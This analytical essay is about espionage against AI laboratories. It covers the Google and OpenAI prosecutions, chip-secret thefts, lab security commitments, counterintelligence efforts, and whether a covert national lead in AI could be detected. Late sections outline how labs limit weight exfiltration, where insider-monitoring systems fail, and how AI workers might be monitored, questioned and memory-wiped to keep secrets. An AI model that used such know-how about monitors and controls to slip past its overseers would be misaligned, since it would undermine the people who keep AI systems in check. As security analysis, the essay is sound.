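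These few cases can't show how often spies succeed, because historians know about them only through defections, confessions, captured papers and opened archives. Spies may look more effective than they were because some secret programmes were never detected, or less effective because some spies were never detected. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy named three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them to the Soviet Union. Hall was not among them, and neither was Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

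Spies also had more time and more people to approach in the older programmes, which lasted for years and employed thousands. A laboratory that relied on automated research might let only a few people know its most important secrets. Fuchs spent 22 months at Los Alamos, longer than some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion to last.

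## What the prosecutions show

The best public evidence about spying on AI companies comes from criminal courts, where prosecutors have to specify what someone took and defence lawyers can dispute it. The two most important cases involve engineers at Google and OpenAI. As of early December 2026, neither man stood convicted of helping a foreign government.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer from China, joined Google in May 2019. He began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Stocktwits' *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’ On Sharing AI Trade Secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. Most of them described the chips, networks and software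 that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

According to the indictment of March 2024, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google caught him uploading more files in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month he resigned, and Google learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. The company searched his network history only after this, and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge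 at a Google building while Ding was in China.

The main theft had therefore gone unnoticed for about 19 months. It might have gone unnoticed for longer if Ding had not promoted his company in public, which an intelligence agent would have had no reason to do.

The company was called Shanghai Zhisuan, and Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. Prosecutors first charged him only with stealing trade secrets, then added economic espionage in February 2025. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

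On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted of espionage, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He had also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting the start-up running. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers relied on those findings when they asked for three months of home confinement.

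On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026) gives the fine as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. By October Ding was appealing his conviction and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The government can impose sanctions without meeting the standard of proof required for a criminal conviction.

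Ding's files were mostly about how to build a supercomputer. An engineer could have learned from them how Google links its chips and divides work among them, but not what the models trained on them could do. The files also gave some advance notice of Google's plans. According to the indictment, they included specifications for the sixth generation of Google's own AI chip, which the company didn't announce until May 2024. A government with those specifications could have better estimated how much computing power Google would soon have, but it would still have missed a lead that came from better algorithms.

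Prosecutors did not show that any government had read the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never transferred them to anyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

### The difference between theft and espionage in law

Congress created both crimes in Ding's case in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both involve stealing a trade secret, which the act defines broadly enough to include business plans as well as designs. They differ in whom the thief means to help. Prosecutors can bring other charges when they can't prove that someone took a trade secret.

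| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The accused took a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The accused took a secret, and knew or intended that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | The accused worked in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |
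| Intercepting oral communications | The accused deliberately recorded other people's private conversation, or tried to | 5 years |

Prosecutors had some evidence that Ding wanted to help China. His presentations to investors cited the country's national AI policies. In late 2023 he applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of international standard, the NE Herald reports. Prosecutors also said he hoped to work on a supercomputer and custom chips with two Chinese government-controlled entities.

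Chhabria ruled that this did not prove that Ding knew or intended, at the relevant time, that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The talent application came months after the copying for which the jury convicted him, so it was weak evidence of his intent while copying. More generally, the Chinese government wants its AI industry to succeed, so almost any Chinese AI start-up helps it in some sense, and the founder will probably flatter official policy when asking for money. If that were enough, nearly every theft for a Chinese company would be espionage.

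The ruling is about Ding's state of mind, so it doesn't show whether Chinese intelligence ever obtained the documents. A foreign service could have broken into his personal account without his knowledge, and the law would still treat him as an ordinary thief. Someone who steals files for a government can also be guilty of economic espionage even if the government never receives them. So an espionage verdict is a poor guide to what a rival government knows.

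### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is more relevant to detection because the secrets at stake were conversations. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, had worked there since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted.

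A team that checks OpenAI's offices for listening devices had found the recorder during a sweep (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). OpenAI told the FBI and used its own models to analyse the device and work out who had planted it.

The FBI alleges that Alfozan had used his wife's account over the previous days to ask a chatbot how to build and encrypt a recorder. It also alleges that he used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's meeting rooms, their calendars and where its leaders met outside partners. Cameras had filmed him near the conference room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed one, and on 5 October the new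 camera filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television. Around the same day, the FBI says, he left a bag in another room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Executives often used the room to discuss OpenAI's technical progress, capabilities, priorities and dealings with the government, according to the complaint. A government trying to detect a rival's lead would want this information. The recorder could not have captured model weights, and executives are unlikely to describe a training method in enough detail to copy. In late September OpenAI had an unreleased model well ahead of its public ones, and a listener might have learned how good the company thought it was and when it would come out.

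A recording would also avoid some of the problems that make a human source's report hard to believe. Analysts could hear the original words rather than a summary, and could check the voices against public interviews. Several executives disagreeing about a test result would be more convincing than one employee's account of it. Executives can still be wrong or over-optimistic, and analysts might have to listen to many hours of talk about budgets before hearing anything useful.

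Whether any government was meant to hear these conversations is in dispute. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any state. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). According to IANS, prosecutors have also found hundreds of audio files on his computer and say they are still investigating what he meant to do with them.

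The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors said Alfozan had planned to fly to Saudi Arabia on 12 October, and that his wife and son left the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) also reports his lawyers' explanation that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month.

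The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bail. At a hearing on 19 October, the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, asked whether the consulate would still pay if bail were $10 million, called the offer a problem and kept Alfozan in custody. On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent.

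The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

A government may help a citizen abroad for many reasons, and Alfozan could have wanted the recordings for himself or for a competitor. If the allegations are true, the case still shows that one employee could get a cheap recorder into a room where OpenAI's leaders discussed their progress. OpenAI's sweep team did well to find it within about two days, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads. But nobody can say how many recorders such teams miss.

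### Chip secrets

Courts have dealt with more thefts from chip makers than from AI laboratories, and the chip cases have also had mixed results. In 2018 US prosecutors accused UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker, and Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese one, of stealing memory-chip technology from the American company Micron. They alleged that a former head of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary had joined UMC and hired Micron engineers, who brought confidential files with them, in one case more than 900. UMC was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, which would have used the stolen technology in its factory.

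UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. In return, prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, including economic espionage. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case. As with Ding, prosecutors could prove that a theft had happened but not that it was linked to the Chinese state.

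South Korean courts have convicted people for passing similar technology to China. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip manufacturing secrets to the Chinese company CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung's technology, alleging that one had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Software that monitors large file transfers, like the systems that eventually caught Ding, would not detect handwritten copying.

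Stolen secrets may also go to buyers from friendly countries. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about the most advanced manufacturing process at TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC and wanted to sell it more. In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

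These secrets would have been of little use to a government trying to judge AI progress. The thefts could help China catch up, because a recipe for memory chips helps a factory make better ones, and AI computers need a great deal of memory. But Samsung and Micron sell their chips, so a rival can buy one, open it and measure how good it is. It doesn't need a spy to find out that it is behind. AI laboratories, by contrast, can use their best models themselves for months before selling them.

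A chip company's order book would be more useful for detection than its manufacturing secrets, because it shows which laboratories are buying chips, how many they want and when they expect delivery. Nvidia's order book would be especially useful, since most laboratories use its chips.

Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with any crime, and China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in writing on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy. The public allegations concern who she is rather than anything she learned. They matter here because a person close to a supplier's chief executive might hear about several laboratories' plans without approaching any of them.

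### Why the cases are a poor measure of penetration

Prosecutions reveal only the spies who are caught and charged. If counterintelligence caught half the spies in AI laboratories and prosecutors charged four in five of those caught, two prosecutions would imply about five spies. If counterintelligence caught only one in twenty and prosecutors charged half of those, two prosecutions would imply about 80. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which figures are closer to the truth, and the services may not know either. Better security at a laboratory could also lead to more prosecutions even as the number of spies there fell.

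The cases also over-represent the theft of documents, because copying files leaves a record that a company can search afterwards. An employee who sat in a meeting and later described it to a foreign officer might leave no evidence at the laboratory. Alfozan allegedly needed a recorder because he had no right to be in the room, whereas an executive could have passed on the same information from memory. Such insider accounts would do the most to reveal a lead, but they are the least likely to result in a court case.

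Many of the thefts that reach court have nothing to do with governments. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took Google's self-driving secrets before joining Uber, received an 18-month sentence in 2020 (Fortune, 2020). President Trump later pardoned him. Levandowski's sentence was longer than Ding's, although his theft stood to benefit an American competitor and Ding's stood to benefit Chinese companies. Anyone who counts every stolen secret as evidence of foreign espionage will overestimate how much rival governments know.

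Official announcements can encourage the same mistake. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence linked it to "the global super intelligence race". Six weeks later Tse found that the government had no account of espionage to offer. Corrections also spread more slowly than the original news. In December IANS was still citing Ding's January conviction for economic espionage without mentioning that Chhabria had overturned it.

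Governments sometimes have good evidence of spying and choose not to use it in court. Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave Los Alamos secrets to the Soviet Union, never faced charges. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its main evidence came from Soviet messages that American codebreakers had secretly deciphered, and a trial would have revealed this. Officers may also leave a spy in place to learn who else is involved, or to feed the spy false information. The FBI watched a network of Russian agents living under false identities in the United States for about a decade before it arrested ten of them in 2010. It didn't arrest Alfozan immediately either, and OpenAI coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

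Other suspects never come to trial because they are abroad. Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after the company confronted him about looking up users' private data. US prosecutors charged him in 2019 with acting as a Saudi agent, but they could not make him return. Hackers who work from their own country are even less likely to be arrested, so human sources appear in court far more often than cyber spies do. When an employee turns down an approach and reports it to company security, as staff at AI companies say has happened, there is usually no court case.

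Trials also come long after the spying. Ding took his first documents in May 2022, and the jury reached its verdict in January 2026, more than three and a half years later. If that is typical, the first trials for thefts from laboratories in late 2026 would take place around 2030. The public record up to December 2026 therefore mostly shows what spies could reach before the laboratories had anything resembling automated research.

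The record of prosecutions also consists almost entirely of cases of spying on the United States and its allies. Chinese courts try espionage cases behind closed doors, and Chinese officials decide which ones to publicise. The prosecutions therefore offer very little evidence about whether American spies would discover a Chinese lead.

The number of cases also depends on how hard a government looks. In early 2023, the Biden administration's Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop rival states from acquiring advanced technology. By the end of 2024 it had brought 25 criminal cases. Many concerned illegal exports rather than stolen secrets, so the total is not a count of spies in AI laboratories. The New York Times, citing six people, reported that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force. A White House official told the newspaper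 that the administration had taken other enforcement and counterintelligence measures to protect American technology.

Some of those measures are too new to judge by their results. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals.

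Figures from the defence industry show how much such counts can depend on reporting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies and universities with access to classified work, identified roughly 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, the reports of suspicious contacts it received fell by almost a third, from about 32,000 to about 22,000. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether spying increased. If prosecutions for technology theft fall now that the strike force has gone, it will be just as hard to tell whether spying has declined or fewer people are investigating it.

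## How well the laboratories are guarded, and how much each side can see

American AI laboratories say they are better prepared for criminals than for a foreign intelligence service that targets them specifically. They have tightened security considerably since 2024, and in June 2026 the US government offered to help. Americans trying to watch Chinese laboratories can read much of their work because the companies publish it, but the Chinese state makes it hard for foreigners to get close to the people who do it.

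### What the laboratories promise

RAND published five security levels in 2024, along with a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, many of which attackers had already used against other targets. It did not grade companies by name. Some of its most urgent advice was basic, such as keeping the weights on a few well-guarded systems and giving fewer people access. This suggests that not every company was doing so. RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

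Anthropic adopted stricter security rules in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Two people now had to approve access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Such a limit works because the weights are so large. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy out two terabytes of weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. At the same speed, a page of test results would take about a hundredth of a second. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect a lead from theft much better than they protect it from detection.

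The security rules in Anthropic's policy were meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and states' untargeted hacking campaigns. They did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, or sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, claimed only that its security could stop motivated non-state attackers. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed types of protection, such as access limits and outside audits, without matching them to RAND's security levels.

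In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend level 3 for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. The recommendations were for the whole industry, and DeepMind did not promise to meet them alone. A laboratory that started on level 4 only after fully automating its research would be too late, because its lead could already be growing quickly.

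These documents suggest that in 2025 the leading laboratories were at about level 3, or slightly lower against insiders. A company has little to gain from admitting that a state could probably steal from it, so the documents' exclusions are more believable than their promises. The laboratories may have reached a higher level since then, but the start-up that took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 showed that staff accounts, at least, were still vulnerable.

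### Guarding people and conversations

AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent said companies wanted more experienced people than they could find. The companies were also growing quickly overall, which may explain part of the increase.

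The laboratories have also restricted access within their offices. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", areas closed to staff who are not on a particular project. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the company's superintelligence team works. Such restrictions hinder detection more than a limit on outgoing data does, because employees can't reveal a breakthrough they don't know about.

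OpenAI's security briefings cover Russian attempts to seduce American diplomats, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The leading laboratories also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' activity and the documents they open. Facade was already running when Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, but Google missed the main theft for about 19 months. Systems of this kind are best at detecting people who open files unrelated to their jobs, and Ding had ordinary reasons to read about Google's AI supercomputers because he worked on their software.

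Companies also have to worry about whom they hire. In a filing before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Companies list many hypothetical risks in such filings, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened. The applicants may not all have been spies, since North Korea has placed many remote workers in foreign companies under false names, largely to collect their salaries.

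Companies sometimes reveal their own secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of its Claude Mythos model in a publicly searchable store of files, and outsiders found it before the company was ready to announce the model. A foreign intelligence service searching the same files would have learned, without recruiting anyone, that a much stronger model existed.

### How far to trust the Gladstone investigation

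In April 2025, Harris and Harris judged security at the leading American laboratories to be much worse than the companies' documents suggest. They thought China had "almost certainly" penetrated every one of these laboratories, and that other countries had probably got into them too. Their investigation took 12 months and included visits to large data centres with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack the sites.

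Readers can't check much of this, because most of the interviewees are unnamed and the brothers blacked out some passages, varying the length of the gaps so that nobody could guess the missing words. They had good reason for this secrecy, since laboratory staff risked their jobs by talking. One former researcher told them that laboratories were cracking down on employees suspected of speaking to the government.

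The public cases they cite do not fully support the conclusion. In one, Chinese hackers sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees, but OpenAI said its defences blocked them. In another, Ding stole from Google, but a judge has since ruled that the theft was not proven to be espionage. In a third, Chinese hackers obtained a key that let them read data on Microsoft's cloud, a serious breach but not of an AI laboratory. These cases show that China wants American technology and has skilled hackers, but not that it has got inside every laboratory.

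The brothers also point out that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals and that Beijing puts pressure on people with family or money in China. The pressure is real, but nationality is a poor way to identify spies. Theodore Hall, who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, was born in New York. If a laboratory treated all its Chinese staff as suspects, most of the people it investigated would be loyal.

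Their most useful finding for detection may be a minor one, that Silicon Valley gossip was "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what the laboratories would do next. The rumours of September and December 2026 only partly fit this description, since both exaggerated what had happened. But if two outside investigators could follow the laboratories' plans through contacts, a foreign service could probably do the same without penetrating the laboratories.

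The brothers acknowledge that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat by the time the investigation came out. The investigation's claim that every laboratory has been penetrated is plausible, but "almost certainly" is stronger than the published evidence supports.

### Honey traps and official figures

More recently, an engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times that a woman had approached him at a New York gym earlier in 2026, according to an IANS report on the newspaper's investigation of 2 December 2026. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious, reported her to Google's security team and later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account.

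A member of that security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy feigns romantic interest to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate at one company, and IANS's summary of the article gives no starting number, so the increase could be from five to nine or from 50 to 95. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also warned staff about such approaches during the year, and their advice included not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Employees who have just been warned will report more strangers, even if no more spies are approaching them.

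The investigation is more persuasive about the range of countries involved and how alarmed the companies were, but it does not show what any spy learned.

Official figures on spying have a different weakness, which is that they mostly cover industries other than AI. An AI company appears in the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's figures only if it is cleared for classified work, and then only among thousands of others. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency identified spying attempts by foreigners equal to about 13% of the suspicious contacts reported to it, up from about 8% in its previous report. The increase hints that spying is not declining, but the percentage may have risen because companies stopped reporting their weakest suspicions.

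The FBI is mainly responsible for catching foreign spies in the United States. After the OpenAI arrest, its director, Kash Patel, called protecting advanced AI a top counterintelligence priority, according to The Korea Daily. Days earlier, Lucas (2026) had reported for NPR, in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, that the bureau's focus on violent crime and immigration was leaving other work understaffed. Counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their posts, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026), a summary of NPR's findings. In several offices the number of squads had halved. Patel had not ordered these cuts directly, but field offices had moved agents to violent crime and immigration work without replacing them.

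NPR relied on five unnamed people, and the FBI disputes its account. Even if the figures are right, they would matter less for AI if the FBI's San Francisco office had kept its staff, since most of the leading laboratories are in its area. If that office also lost staff, the companies' own security teams would have to do more of the work, and they can't tap a suspect's phone or follow a foreign diplomat.

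### What the government offers

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, was meant to bring the government and the laboratories closer together. It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA's AI Security Center was to take part.

The government could tell companies what it knows about the hackers targeting them and join them in practice attacks on their systems. It could also help vet staff, protect data centres and support security research that companies can't do alone, the kind of help RAND thought level 5 would require. The memorandum offers technical support like that given to defence contractors, and singles out distillation as a threat.

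The offer is weak because a company can turn it down. NSPM-11 sets no minimum level of security and no penalty for ignoring the problem. The help also depends on funding from Congress, and companies cannot sue to receive help. A laboratory could accept the free warnings and put off the expensive changes. A company might also hesitate to let the government vet its staff, though many defence contractors accept this as a condition of their work.

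NSPM-11 also orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI, from chips to finished applications, and calls for a State Department plan to share the findings with allies. The AI training it orders across the national security agencies could help CIA case officers, who, according to Mulligan, often don't know enough about AI to recognise an important report. The 2025 AI Action Plan had already told the agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign AI. A second order within a year suggests that the White House still wanted more than it was getting.

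### The DeepSeek surprise

The best-known American failure to see a Chinese advance involved a company that made little effort to hide its work. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024, along with a detailed paper on the model's training. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasoned step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call".

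Officials had plenty of warning about DeepSeek. Its low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, it previewed its reasoning model that November, and specialists who followed Chinese AI had written about the company. Most senior officials had not paid attention, so their surprise is weak evidence that China can keep secrets. It mainly shows how easily a government can overlook a rival when it believes it is comfortably ahead, as the CIA did before the first Soviet atomic test.

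DeepSeek's hardware was harder to judge. The company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s. Both statements could be true, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one run. But if Wang was right, DeepSeek had enough computing power for a great deal of research that its papers didn't describe, and outsiders had no reliable way to check his figure.

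By 2026 the US government seemed to know more. In February a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred it from buying, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The model had not come out yet, and the official would not say how the government knew. If the claim was right, American intelligence could at least learn which chips an unreleased Chinese model was trained on. The joint advisory on distillation that September was less reassuring, since some of its dates can't be right.

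### What the Chinese state keeps out of sight

China makes human sources unusually hard to recruit. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese security services had killed or imprisoned at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. The CIA has been trying to rebuild its network since then. In 2025 it published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch, which suggests that it still lacked good access to them.

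Chinese law also discourages people from talking. A revision that took effect in July 2023 widened the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security. A researcher who described an unpublished training method to a foreign friend might therefore be charged with spying, whereas American researchers who talk about their work at parties usually risk only their jobs.

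The Chinese government has also limited travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Around the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country while they reviewed the sale. That restriction concerned a business deal, but it also kept anyone from meeting the founders abroad.

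Travel limits are a serious obstacle because a case officer can meet a Chinese scientist much more safely in Singapore or Paris than in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in Paris, on a trip the Soviet authorities had allowed.

Close ties between companies and the state also give foreign intelligence services more possible sources. Officials who approve a laboratory's funding or allocate its chips have to know something about its plans. An American service might find it easier to read a ministry's messages than to recruit one of the laboratory's engineers.

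### What open releases give away

Chinese companies reveal a lot about their progress by publishing their models. When a developer makes a model's weights public, the model is called *open-weight*, and anyone can download it and test it for as long as they like. The US government's AI testing centre did this with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the leading models. Epoch AI had estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. China can't examine the best American models this way, because their developers sell access but keep the weights private.

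Companies also reveal information when they raise money. Two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had to publish their losses and research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic had to make similar disclosures before its own listing.

This evidence shows only the minimum that a company can do. Alibaba publishes many models but has kept the weights of some of its strongest ones private, and any company could hide its best model entirely. Still, a Chinese laboratory would have to hide a large advance to be secretly ahead. Suppose that public Chinese models are seven months behind public American ones, and that American laboratories have internal models three months ahead of what they sell. A Chinese laboratory would then need an internal model more than ten months ahead of its own public one to have any lead.

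The same three months would be enough to give an American laboratory a covert lead. If the Chinese laboratories released everything they had, anyone comparing public models would see a gap of seven months when the real gap was ten.

If a Chinese laboratory pulled far ahead, it might stop publishing, and the silence could be a clue, as it was for Georgy Flyorov in 1942. But the laboratory could avoid giving this clue by continuing to release weaker models, and a company that stopped publishing for commercial reasons could set off a false alarm.

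### Which side could better hide a lead

China could probably keep a lead secret for longer than the United States could. Its government can restrict travel, watch researchers closely and punish people who talk. American laboratories are clustered in a small region full of investors, journalists and competitors. William Hannas of Georgetown University told the Los Angeles Times that Silicon Valley gives spies access to innovations "at their earliest stages" (Winton and Jarvie, in *China’s spy network in the Golden State*). An intelligence service that hears about a method while researchers are still discussing it has more time to judge what it means.

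The United States is more likely than China to have a lead to hide. Its companies are ahead and have most of the chips, and by late 2026 they were openly describing internal models better than anything on sale. The United States is also worse at keeping secrets, which favours detection. If China did get ahead, American officials might be slow to find out, and they would also have to give up the belief that they were winning.

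The evidence for this asymmetry is only moderately strong. It rests on laws, press reports and the CIA's losses more than a decade ago, and no known case shows a Chinese laboratory hiding a large lead in AI. The United States also has very capable codebreakers and hackers, whose successes do not normally become public. They could make up for a shortage of human sources, though nobody outside government can say by how much.

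American laboratories may be less secure than the small number of confirmed breaches suggests, because a victim may not know that it has lost anything, or may know and keep quiet. Former FBI officials said that technology companies and US officials had sometimes played down or suppressed suspected spying to protect business (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026, *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley*).

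The Nvidia case suggests that governments still keep suspected espionage quiet. US officials reportedly believe that Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed, who had an affair with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. She faces no charges, China denies the allegation, and Nvidia's board does not think the company lost any secrets. Dorfman and Cadell recount a New York Times report that President Trump had known of the suspicion for a year and kept it quiet for fear of damaging Nvidia.

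Public silence is weak evidence that a laboratory has not been penetrated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a foreign service has penetrated a particular laboratory, and that the public would hear of a real penetration within a year only 10% of the time. A year without news should then lower the estimate only from 50% to about 47%. If the public heard of 80% of penetrations, the same quiet year would lower it to about 17%. Victims and governments have many reasons to say nothing, so the 10% figure is probably closer to the truth.

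## Whether automated research makes spying harder or easier

Most of the public evidence about spying on AI companies dates from a time when people still did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, fewer people will know a laboratory's secrets, so a foreign intelligence service will have fewer people to recruit. But the service will still be able to attack the computers that hold the secrets, and it will have its own AI systems to help.

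### A workforce that can't talk to outsiders

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives the fullest argument that automation would help a laboratory hide a lead. It describes a researcher on an imaginary military project in North Korea. The researcher can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests and never has a private conversation with a colleague. Officials study everything the researcher writes for signs of disloyalty. They may invent news about other parts of the project so that nobody works out its overall aim.

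Few employers could run a research project this way, because people would refuse to join or work badly. The author argues that the same measures would cause little difficulty with AI workers. An AI system doesn't go home in the evening. Its managers can record everything it reads and writes, question it as much as they like and erase its memory when it finishes a task.

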